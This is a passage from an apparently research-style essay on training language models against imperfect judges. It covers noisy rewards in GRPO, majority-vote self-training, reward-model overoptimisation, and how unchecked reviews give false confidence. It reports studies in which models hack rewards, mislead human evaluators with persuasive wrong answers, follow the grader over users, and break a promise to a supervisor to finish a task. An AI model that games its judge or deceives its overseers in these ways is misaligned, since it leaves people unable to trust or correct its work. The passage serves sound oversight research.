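| Correct labels | 81.2% | 87.0% |

The weaker teachers were right only 43.1% and 52.6% of the time, yet their unfiltered labels did not make the students worse. This is good evidence that strong students can ignore many errors. But the share of the possible gain from correct labels that students achieved ranged from 12% for OLMo2-13B to 87% for Qwen3-14B. Keeping only the labels on which two teachers agreed helped OLMo2-13B and slightly hurt Qwen3-14B. The filter that uses a task with known answers recovered nearly all of the possible gain for both, but it became less reliable when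 the new task had a different format from that task.

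## What happens when the verdicts are used as rewards?

A student model trained on labels learns to predict a judge's verdicts on a fixed set of items. A developer can also let the model write its own answers and use the verdicts on them as rewards. The training data then changes as the model changes, because the judge evaluates only answers that the current model writes.

A widely used algorithm for this is *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which became well known through DeepSeek's R1 model. It repeats four steps:

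1. Sample a group of answers, say eight, to the same prompt (a question or task).
2. Score each answer. In the simplest case, an answer gets 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 if not.
3. Subtract the group's average score from each score, and divide by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The result is the answer's *advantage*.
4. Adjust the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

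If the judge accepts two answers out of eight, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each accepted answer has an advantage of 1.73, and each rejected answer has an advantage of −0.58. If the judge accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

### Why the sign of J decides the outcome

Rad and colleagues worked out what GRPO does to a single prompt when the judge makes mistakes. Suppose the judge accepts each correct answer with probability t and each wrong answer with probability f, so that Youden's J is t − f. The expected score is t for a correct answer and f for a wrong one. Step 3 subtracts the same average from both, which leaves their difference at t − f, and then divides both by the same standard deviation σ. In a large group, the expected gap is therefore

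advantage of a correct answer − advantage of a wrong answer = J/σ.

Let p be the probability that the model answers the prompt wrongly. The update changes the log odds of a wrong answer by an amount proportional to p(1 − p) × J/σ, since the model can compare right and wrong answers only if it samples both. A small change in the log odds changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. With a learning rate η, this gives

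rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)².

Everything on the right-hand side except J is positive. If J is above zero, p falls towards 0 and the model ends up always right. If J is zero, p only drifts by chance, and if J is below zero, p rises towards 1. The size of J affects how fast p moves but not where it ends up.

This result is the strongest support for using weak judges, and it requires no repeated votes, panel or known answers. With enough training, a judge that accepts 51% of correct answers and 49% of wrong ones would make the model perfect on that prompt. GRPO works even with judges as lenient as those who checked the feedback on student programs. Subtracting the group's average removes the effect of their leniency, and even a J of about 0.2 then pushes the model in the right direction.

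Noise can still slow training. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect judge, but their equation implies that the slowdown grows as the model improves. If the judge misjudges a quarter of correct answers and a quarter of wrong ones, reducing p from 50% to 10% takes about 2.4 times as long as with a perfect judge, and reducing it to 1% takes about 4.9 times as long. When a perfect judge scores a nearly perfect model, the scores hardly vary, and dividing by their small standard deviation magnifies the few differences. A noisy judge's errors keep the standard deviation large, so the differences are magnified less.

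Many developers also penalise the model for moving far from its original behaviour. Training then settles where the penalty balances the reward. Rad and colleagues show that this point depends on J, so noise does change where the model ends up.

### An experiment with deliberately wrong rewards

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python programs. They used 10,239 problems for training and another 594 to measure accuracy. Automatic tests determined which programs were correct, and the researchers reversed some of these verdicts at random before using them as rewards. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of those 594 problems. The table shows its average accuracy over five runs of 1,410 steps each.

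| Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Accuracy rose when J was above zero, barely moved at zero and collapsed below it, as the theory predicts. The formula also explains why rejecting correct programs did less harm than accepting wrong ones at the same J. Most programs were wrong at first, so a judge that accepted no wrong programs accepted very few programs. That made σ small, so the initial gap J/σ was about 1.6, compared with 0.7 for the judge that accepted 70% of wrong programs.

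Accuracy still differed with J when training stopped, so the runs don't show that noisy rewards eventually lead to the same accuracy as correct ones. Rad and colleagues take no position on where accuracy would have ended. The collapse at J = −0.1 was surprisingly fast, given that J = 0.3 gained only a few points. They suggest that failing models wrote longer answers, which the software cut off and scored as zero, lowering J further.

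### What an average J can hide

The theory assumes that the model already gives a correct answer sometimes. If p is exactly 1, there are no correct answers to reinforce, so GRPO can only make an existing ability more reliable. The theory also assumes that the judge is equally likely to accept every wrong answer to a prompt. If the judge accepts one particular wrong answer more often than the correct ones, the model can learn to give that answer even though J is positive at the start.

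J also has to be positive on each prompt, but developers usually measure it over many prompts together. Suppose J is 0.8 on 40% of prompts and −0.2 on the other 60%, for an average of 0.2. A model that starts out right 60% of the time on every prompt would become always right on the first group and always wrong on the second, so its overall accuracy would fall to 40%.

A model can even learn nothing from verdicts with a high overall J. Suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard, and the model is right 90% of the time on the easy ones and 10% of the time on the hard ones. A judge that accepts every answer to an easy prompt and rejects every answer to a hard one accepts 90% of all correct answers and 10% of all wrong ones, so its overall J is 0.8. But GRPO only compares answers to the same prompt, and this judge gives all of those the same score, so every advantage is zero.

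Both examples, like the theory, assume that the model learns each prompt separately. An experiment by Lv and colleagues suggests that this can be too pessimistic. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, reports that reversing all rewards on 40% of questions barely hurt Qwen2.5-7B. J was −1 on those questions and 1 on the rest, an average of 0.2. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct.

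The same model parameters produce the answers to all questions, so learning to answer 60% of them correctly also improves the model's answers to the rest, unless it can tell which questions have reversed rewards. But this protection isn't reliable. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of questions had reversed rewards, although an average J of 0.4 should merely have slowed its learning.

### When the model's own majority sets the reward

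In *test-time reinforcement learning*, which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, the model supplies its own rewards. It answers a question many times, often 64, and the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. Answers that match it get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. This requires no answer key, so a developer can train the model on the very questions she wants it to answer.

If the majority is right, every reward is correct and J is 1. If it is wrong, every correct answer gets 0 and some wrong answers get 1, so J is negative. Most rewards can still be correct when the majority is wrong. According to Gupta and Joshi, only 37% of the majority labels in Zuo and colleagues' work were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were. *CoRE* (2026) explains that many wrong answers disagree with the wrong label and so correctly get no reward. This preserves part of the training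 signal, but on those questions GRPO reinforces only wrong answers.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of wrong labels. *Population-majority bias* means that the answer the model gives most often is wrong. *Finite-rollout variation* means that, by chance, the majority of a limited sample differs from the answer the model would give most often in an unlimited one. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the model is right with probability q, and V is the probability that a sample of m answers has an unrepresentative majority. Then

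probability of a wrong label = V if q is above one half, and 1 − V if q is below one half,

where V ≤ exp(−2m(q − 1/2)²).

V shrinks exponentially as m grows, again by Hoeffding's bound. More samples do not reduce population-majority bias, and the share of correct labels approaches the model's limiting accuracy, which is the share of questions with q above one half.

Votes alone generally cannot show which population majorities are wrong, so Wang and colleagues designed their method to address only the variation. It makes more cautious updates when the vote is close, and it matched or beat the strongest earlier method in 24 of 30 comparisons across models and test sets.

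### What happens over repeated rounds

Each round of training changes the model that votes in the next round. As a simple example, suppose the model answers each question three times per round, and training makes its probability of answering correctly equal to the probability that the majority answer is correct. A competence of q on a question then becomes 3q² − 2q³ after one round. Model A starts with a competence of 0.9 on half the questions and 0.4 on the other half. Model B starts with 0.7 on 70% of the questions and 0.4 on the other 30%.

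| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of Model A | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy of Model B | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Model A starts out more accurate than the other model but ends up less accurate, because each model approaches the limiting accuracy it had at the start. In both models, agreement among the answers rises every round, so a developer watching the reward would see what looks like steady progress in either case. Model A's average agreement with its own most likely answer rises from 75% to almost 100% while its accuracy falls by 15 percentage points.

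The outcome is also hard to reverse. After training, Model A almost never gives a correct answer to the questions it has lost, so even correct rewards would rarely have a correct answer to reinforce. An unlimited vote would have produced the same wrong answers, but the developer could have discarded them and still had the original model.

When two answers are almost equally common, chance also affects which one wins. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, found that random variation in the first few votes can decide the winner, after which the reward widens its lead. In one simulated example, the answer that started in second place won 30% of the time. They also trained real models on multiple-choice questions and counted a question as decided once one answer reached a probability of 95%. In the runs continued for 300 steps, no other answer overtook the winner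 on any of the 1,792 decided questions. Chance can therefore move a question at 0.49 towards the right answer, or one at 0.51 towards a wrong answer, but usually only near the start of training.

### When wrong labels cancel across questions

Models A and B learn each question separately, and real models don't. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) measured how much this matters. They took the same sampled answers and compared the update that majority labels would produce with the update that correct labels would produce. Their measure, the cosine, is 1 if two updates change the model in the same direction, 0 if the directions are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. After correction for sampling noise, their estimates for five models were all between 0.997 and 1.013. (Noise can push an estimate slightly above 1.)

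In a typical batch, a question's own rewards caused less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it, and the other questions caused the rest. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B, 76 of 256 questions had a wrong majority answer, but the combined update was still expected to make correct answers more likely on 82% of those 76. On this account, wrong labels do lasting harm only if they push the model in a common direction, because the effects of unrelated errors mostly cancel in a large batch. This is the averaging argument again, applied across questions instead of across votes on one question.

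A short training run gave some support. The majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, none of which the researchers deliberately trained on. After 20 steps of training on majority labels for other problems, the majority answer was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. About 4% of the problems that started with a correct majority answer lost it.

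But the model improved mostly by more reliably giving the answers it already favoured. On MATH-500, the accuracy of a single answer rose by 23.7 percentage points, while the accuracy of the majority vote over 64 answers rose by only 2.6, from 74.7% to 77.2%. With correct labels, majority-vote accuracy reached 84.5%. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that two updates can agree closely at each step and still lead to different results, because small shared errors accumulate. The illustration with Models A and B is therefore too pessimistic about individual questions, but majority voting still set a rough limit on what this model learned from itself.

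### Gains and collapses in self-training

Self-training can produce large gains. Gupta and Joshi report that Zuo and colleagues' method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Weiqin Wang and colleagues report an increase from 26.5% to 47.1% for Qwen3-8B. They raised this to 52.7% by giving more weight to answers the model was confident in and using different pseudo-labels for different subgroups of answers. Althoubi found that confidence weighting did not reliably improve voting, so the subgroups may account for much of the extra gain.

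These figures may overstate how well the method works, because some Qwen models improve with almost any reward. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Models from other families improved little or got worse. When given the first 60% of each problem's text, the same Qwen model reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, which suggests that many of them were in its training data. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

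Longer training often fails. One large study in the survey tested several rewards that models can compute from their own outputs. All of them eventually led to collapse, by roughly 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. In one of the study's majority-vote runs, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. In another study, the accuracy of the model's answers fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the reward rose.

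*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that after 846 steps of training on science problems, Qwen2.5-3B gave 0 as its final answer to unrelated questions. Asked how much sucrose a solution needed, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams and then answered 0. All its sampled answers agreed, so each one earned the full reward.

We would not expect this from either the theory for single questions or the cancellation of unrelated errors. Zero was presumably not the most common answer to most of these questions at the start. But answering 0 everywhere is one simple change that increases agreement on every question, so the updates from different questions reinforce each other instead of cancelling.

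### How often is the majority wrong, and can a tool correct it?

Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) found in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that the majority answer is wrong much more often on harder questions. Gupta and Joshi cite measured rates of 25.85% on MATH-500 and 73.33% on the harder AIME 2024, so unaided majority labels would be wrong for almost three in four questions on a test like AIME 2024.

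Liao and colleagues try to correct the vote with evidence from outside it. A second language model reads each answer and writes a short Python program that recalculates the result. An answer that matches the program's output counts as several votes, typically five, and any other answer counts as one. The winner of the weighted vote becomes the pseudo-label. These labels did better than ordinary majority labels in all 15 comparisons, which covered five models and three sets of mathematics problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy rose from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024 and from 73.0% to 74.6% on MATH-500.

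For that model, only about a quarter of the answers that passed the check were correct. But the check passed 51.5% of correct answers and about 23% of wrong ones (inferred from the paper's other figures), so its J was about 0.28. That is enough for its verdicts to help as extra weight in a vote. Counting only the answers that passed was less reliable because it discarded nearly half the correct ones.

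Using a much smaller checking model, with half a billion parameters, lowered average accuracy to 14.3%, compared with 15.7% for ordinary majority labels. When given an answer to check, the model often copied it into its program and printed it, so wrong answers passed easily.

The largest improvement came on logic puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth. The model solved 52.1% of these before training, 48.6% after training on its own majority answers, and 78.5% after training with a logic program checking its solutions. The two training runs differed only in where the labels came from. On AIME 2024, by contrast, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B still got about four in five answers wrong, and checking cannot help on problems where the model never gives a correct answer.

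### Random errors against systematic ones

Wilson and colleagues also compared random and systematic errors at equal rates. When they reversed about 20% of correct rewards at random, the cosine between the resulting update and the correct one stayed at 1.01. When they reversed the same share by a rule that rejected the longest correct answers and accepted the shortest wrong ones, the cosine fell to 0.29. When the rule reversed 31% of rewards, the cosine was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction even though more than two thirds of the rewards were right. This is unusually clean evidence that the pattern of errors matters as well as their number, but it concerns single updates, not complete training runs.

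In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to completion on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with different faults built into the judge. The table shows the share of new problems that each of two models answered correctly in one attempt.

| Fault in the judge | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
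| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors lowered scores by at most 14 points, even when they affected half of all wrong or half of all correct answers. Systematically rejecting correct answers did little harm either, because the models learned to avoid whatever the judge rejected. When a judge rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved almost normally.

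Systematically accepting wrong answers was much worse, and the extent of the harm depended on what else the model did when it used the trigger. With "Certainly", the models opened with that word and then mostly calculated as before. They got the full reward whatever the result, so the reward provided little incentive to improve. With "python", they wrote something like a program and made up its output. At the start, ordinary attempts were correct only about a fifth of the time, while attempts with "python" always earned the reward, so training reinforced the invented outputs before the model had learned to calculate.

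Egashira and colleagues found that the judge's initial error rate did not predict such outcomes. A judge that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct value made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but it produced worse models. The one-sided judge probably taught them to consistently overestimate or consistently underestimate. A fault did less harm when it was less consistent. When the judge accepted "python" answers only half the time, the models did not exploit the fault and learned almost as well as with a perfect judge.

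The error rates in this comparison weren't equal throughout. The random faults always affected half of the relevant answers, whereas in some of the systematic cases the judge came to accept nearly 100% of wrong answers, as the models learned to trigger the fault. But a developer faces the same problem, because training can change a judge's error rate after she has measured it.

Whether a real judge's errors are harmless depends largely on whether it rejects correct answers or accepts wrong ones. Programs that compare an answer with an answer key mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) found that most of one such program's errors came from a stray full stop or line break, which a model can easily learn to leave out. Language-model judges more often accept wrong answers. In one MATH-500 test that Gupta and Joshi cite, such a judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers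 and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Its J of 0.50 would guarantee success if those errors were random. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that if the errors follow a pattern the model can reproduce, the reward can rise while correctness falls, and that what a developer observes during training is generally not enough to detect this.

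## Does a judge stay better than chance when a model is trained to satisfy it?

Rad and colleagues' theory assumes that a judge accepts correct answers at one fixed rate and wrong answers at another. But the rate for wrong answers depends on which wrong answers the model currently gives, and training changes those. Jury theorems don't account for this because they take the items being judged as given, and a jury's verdict in one trial doesn't change the evidence in the next.

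### Three kinds of answer

An illustration with invented numbers shows how J can fall even if the judge treats every answer exactly as before. Suppose a model gives three kinds of answer to some type of question:

- Correct answers make up 39% of the total at the start, and the judge accepts 80% of them.
- Ordinary errors make up 60%, and the judge accepts 30% of them.
- A rare persuasive error makes up 1%, and the judge accepts it 95% of the time.

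At first the judge accepts 31% of all wrong answers, so J is 0.49. Suppose also that training makes each kind of answer grow or shrink according to how its acceptance rate compares with the average:

rate of change of a share = share × (its acceptance rate − average acceptance rate).

Biologists call this the replicator equation and use it to describe competition between strategies. In its solution, each share at time t is proportional to its starting share times exp(acceptance rate × t). The unit of time depends on how fast the model learns.

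| Time | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 39% | 80% | 90% | 78% | 52% | 24% | 9% |
| Ordinary errors | 60% | 17% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Persuasive error | 1% | 4% | 8% | 22% | 48% | 76% | 91% |
| Answers the judge accepts | 50% | 72% | 80% | 83% | 87% | 91% | 94% |
| J | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.01 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.15 |

Ordinary errors disappear quickly, and correct answers take most of their place. But the persuasive error grows the whole time, and accuracy eventually falls towards zero. For correct answers, the equation above becomes

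rate of change of accuracy = accuracy × (1 − accuracy) × J,

so accuracy peaks at the moment J reaches zero. A developer who watched only the share of accepted answers would see it rise throughout.

The final result depends on the kind of wrong answer the judge accepts most often, not on the judge's average. If the judge accepted the persuasive error 79% of the time instead of 95%, J would start at 0.492 instead of 0.489, and accuracy would rise to 100%. Accuracy would also rise to 100% with a much weaker judge that accepts 60% of correct answers and 55% of every kind of wrong answer, though its J is only 0.05. If the persuasive error started out a hundred times rarer, it would still overtake the correct answers, at about time 55 instead of 24.

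Repeated voting would help here if the judge's verdict on each answer varied randomly from vote to vote. With enough votes, the majority would accept every correct answer and every persuasive error, so the ratio between them would stop changing and accuracy would settle at 97.5%. Voting would not help if the judge always rejected the same fifth of correct answers.

Real training can be less or more prone to persuasive errors than this example. Training cannot reinforce a persuasive error that the model never produces, and the model may stop producing a rare one by chance. But a real model can produce far more than three kinds of answer, so training has many more chances to find one that the judge wrongly prefers.

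### Picking the best of many attempts

A developer can run into the same problem without training anything, by sampling many answers and keeping one that the judge approves of. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives how often this works. If she samples N answers to a question and picks at random among those the judge accepts, she gets a correct one with probability

P × (1 − (1 − s)^N),

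where s is the probability that the judge accepts an answer and P is the share of accepted answers that are correct. More samples bring the result closer to P but never above it. For the three kinds of answer in the example, P is 62%, and ten samples are enough to come within a tenth of a percentage point of it.

Suppose she instead asks the judge about each answer so often that she knows its exact acceptance rate, and keeps the answer with the highest rate. She gets a correct answer 91% of the time with 8 samples, 37% with 100, and less than 1% with 500. The persuasive error has the highest acceptance rate, so she keeps it whenever it appears, and a larger sample is more likely to include it. Averaging removes all the random error from the judge's scores, which makes it easier to find the answer that the judge most overrates. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports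 that the optimal number of samples for this kind of *resampling* is also finite and low in real tests.

Errors that persuade most judges are common on some tasks. Iyengar found that a third of 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones. But on GPQA science questions, the majority verdict rejected more of the wrong answers and, with 64 candidate answers per question, raised the rate of correct final answers by 4.8 percentage points.

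Wrong answers also become harder to catch as models improve. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and used more thorough tests to find wrong programs that the original tests had passed. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. The tests were the same for every model, so a developer who measured the tests' error rate on an old model would badly underestimate it for a new one.

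### Overoptimised reward models

Companies often use scores from a *reward model*, which predicts the answers people prefer, as rewards in training. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens when a policy is optimized too far for such scores. They used a large reward model in place of the human judge and trained smaller reward models on its verdicts. As the policy moved away from its original behaviour, the large model's scores for the policy's answers rose at first, then stalled or fell.

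They measured this movement by the *KL divergence*, which is zero if the policy gives every answer as often as before and grows as the two distributions separate. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how far a policy can usefully move if its reward model has learned from M comparisons between answers. In their theory, the largest possible improvement grows in proportion to

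√(the smaller of log M and K),

where K is the KL divergence. Once K reaches about log M, further movement gains nothing and risks overoptimisation. To double the useful distance, a developer therefore has to square the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the best improvement depends on M, the number of comparisons. They used up to 300,000 comparisons from a reward model with 70 billion parameters to train much smaller reward models. The best improvement each small model could produce closely followed the predicted curve, even when the researchers added random noise that changed about a third of the labels. More comparisons can therefore average out random mistakes, but only slowly. The researchers knew where each policy's improvement peaked only because they could consult the large model.

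Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes similar deterioration in direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy directly on preferences. It also warns that judges with better reasoning are not necessarily harder to exploit.

### An experiment with human judges

Human judges may be vulnerable too. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this on small, now long outdated models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Some models answered two-choice questions about a long passage and argued for their answers, and others wrote programs. The rewards imitated human judgment. For the questions, they came from a reward model trained either on people's verdicts on similar arguments or on general preferences between chatbot answers.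 For the programs, they came from the two easiest tests for each problem.

People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. The 35 people who judged the arguments had three minutes per question, and the ten programming students had ten minutes per program. The last column of the table covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

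| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but the share of their answers that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. In the first row, the evaluators went from better than chance to worse than chance. The trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators tried. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy rose, and wrong answers misled evaluators far less often.

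Later work has considerably weakened this evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training code cut off the passages so early that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the questions had become unanswerable. The reward models never received the passages. The model therefore had little chance to learn the right answers, and the rewards could hardly favour them, so it could learn little except persuasive writing.

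Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with the general reward model, using a newer policy model, step-by-step reasoning and the full passages. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they again removed most of the text, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall. They did not repeat the human evaluations or the programming experiment, in which the code had cut off about a third of the problems.

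In a reply printed in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen's team argues that a judge without the passage is realistic, because people with little time cannot check long documents either. That is true of much real oversight. The experiment suggests that a model trained to satisfy a judge who cannot check the facts can become better at misleading people who can, at least if they have only three minutes. But it doesn't show that training made a good judge unreliable, because a judge without the passage has almost no information about correctness to begin with.

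### Models that follow the grader

In the example with three kinds of answer, the model has to produce the persuasive error by chance before training can reinforce it. A model that works out what its judge rewards could find such errors on new items much faster. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this tendency *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They measured it in four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved from early to late in a training run without safety training.

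When the grader rewards what users want, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that tries to help them. To tell the two apart, the researchers gave the models false beliefs by training two copies of each version on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred another. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The difference in how often the two copies used a given style showed how strongly they followed the grader. Other pairs of documents set the grader against OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law.

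Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from the early model versions to the late ones. Gaps between users, leadership and the law changed comparatively little, so the later models had not simply become more responsive to every authority.

A test of honesty showed the same trend. A model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, then needed that tool to finish its task. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when its documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when the two preferences were swapped. The early version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

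Højmark and colleagues also tested models that another organisation, Redwood Research, had trained to cheat on programming tests. For gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, the average gap on one coding style rose from 33 percentage points to 86 after this training. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15.

This is good evidence that training can strengthen reward-seeking, although the trend over time comes from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. The study did not test whether the later models' mistakes were harder to detect. But if a model does whatever it predicts its grader will reward, a grader that is right on 95% of ordinary items offers little protection on the other 5%, because the model may recognise those items and give the wrong answer that the grader rewards.

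### Errors that reviewers miss

Bowkis and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI agents that do alignment research. Training on human reviewers' feedback makes the mistakes they catch rarer, but it doesn't reduce the ones they miss and can even reward them. The remaining mistakes are therefore increasingly those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

This can happen even while the research improves. In the example with three kinds of answer, total errors fall from 61% to 10% by time 8, but the persuasive error grows from under 2% of all errors to three quarters. A reviewer who rejected most wrong answers at the start would accept most of the wrong answers at time 8. Her earlier record would make her too confident in what she had approved.

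Bowkis and colleagues also warn that AI agents may make mistakes that no human researcher would, so reviewers may not think to look for them. Agents can also produce more research than people have time to check carefully. Human researchers face pressure to please reviewers too, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that the pressure on AI research is greater because agents are trained directly for approval. They acknowledge that many errors by current models are still fairly easy to catch, so their argument applies mainly to harder work in future.

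Even research without individual errors can create false confidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next AI agent is not secretly pursuing its own goals. If the papers all rely on the same theory of how such agents behave, they may all be wrong for the same reason.

For example, suppose a paper has a 90% chance of reporting that an agent is safe if it is, and a 30% chance if it isn't. Ten independent papers that all report safety multiply the odds that the agent is safe by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. But suppose there is also a 10% chance that their shared theory is false, in which case every paper reports safety whatever the truth. Then the ten reports multiply the odds by only about 4. If safety and danger seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability of danger is now about 20%, compared with about 1 in 59,000 if the theory were certain to be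 true.

Reviewing each paper more carefully would not fix this mistake, because every paper may be sound given its assumptions. Reviewers would have to know which assumptions the papers share. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can depend on one another even if no two of them are correlated. Relying on a few key papers simplifies the calculation, but if an agent selects them, the developer has to trust its selection.

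### Stopping in time and refreshing the judge

Weak judges can still be useful for training. In the example with three kinds of answer, accuracy more than doubles before it falls, so a developer who stopped training at the right time would get a much better model. The timing doesn't have to be exact, because accuracy is about 80% or higher from time 4 to time 15.

Limiting how far the policy moves, with a penalty that grows with the KL divergence, has the same effect as stopping early. As Aouad and colleagues explain, the best policy under such a penalty gives each answer in proportion to

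original probability × exp(β × reward),

where a larger β means a weaker penalty. This is the solution of the replicator equation with β in place of t. In the example, a penalty with β = 8 would therefore hold accuracy at 90% however long training continued.

To choose β or the stopping time, the developer needs evidence that doesn't come from the judge. If experts can establish the right answers to 200 questions, she can measure the current model's accuracy to within about four percentage points and stop when it no longer rises. She has to use the current model's answers because the judge's error rate on earlier answers may no longer apply. For work that no expert can check reliably, she can still limit how far the policy moves, but she has to guess the limit.

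She can also update the judge as the model changes. If she retrains the judge in the example at time 8 so that it accepts the persuasive error only 60% of the time, accuracy rises again and reaches 98% by time 16. Sometimes it is enough to adjust the score an answer needs to pass. Iyengar found that 16 of 19 reward models passed more wrong answers from a stronger model than from a weaker one when both had the same passing score. When he set a separate passing score for each model, so that 90% of that model's correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did, as one would expect by chance. Tests that a program either passes or fails have no score to adjust.

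Retraining the judge works only if someone can recognise the persuasive error. If the people who label the new examples also find the error convincing, the updated judge will keep accepting it. Bowkis and colleagues consider continued training on new data a promising way to keep an agent's performance from declining as its work changes, but this training doesn't help people evaluate work they couldn't evaluate before.

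Training against an imperfect judge sometimes keeps helping. In the corrected experiment by Chandna and colleagues, accuracy rose by 23 percentage points even though the reward model had learned from general preferences between chatbot answers, not from an answer key. Perhaps the reward model, once it was given the passage, scored no kind of wrong answer higher than the correct ones, in which case longer training would have been safe. Or perhaps it did score some kind of wrong answer higher, but training stopped before such answers became common. The rise in accuracy is compatible with both explanations.

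## Can known answers, debate or decomposition restore the guarantee?

A developer needs evidence from outside the judge to know whether her labels are right, because votes, patterns of agreement and peer-prediction scores can all look the same whether the majority is right or systematically wrong about some kind of item. Items with known answers let her distinguish the two cases, because she can count how many of them the majority labeled incorrectly.

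### What an audit can show

Suppose an expert checks 300 labels picked at random from a training set and finds no mistakes. If 1% of the labels were wrong, the expert would find no mistakes only about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. The developer can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the labels are wrong. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, because n checks without an error put the upper limit at about 3/n. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 checks without an error. If the expert finds three mistakes among the 300, the limit rises to about 2.6%.

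This guarantee requires only a random sample of the labels and an expert who checks them correctly. The judges don't have to be independent or beat chance. The guarantee covers systematic errors as well as random ones, and 300 checks are as informative about a million labels as about ten thousand.

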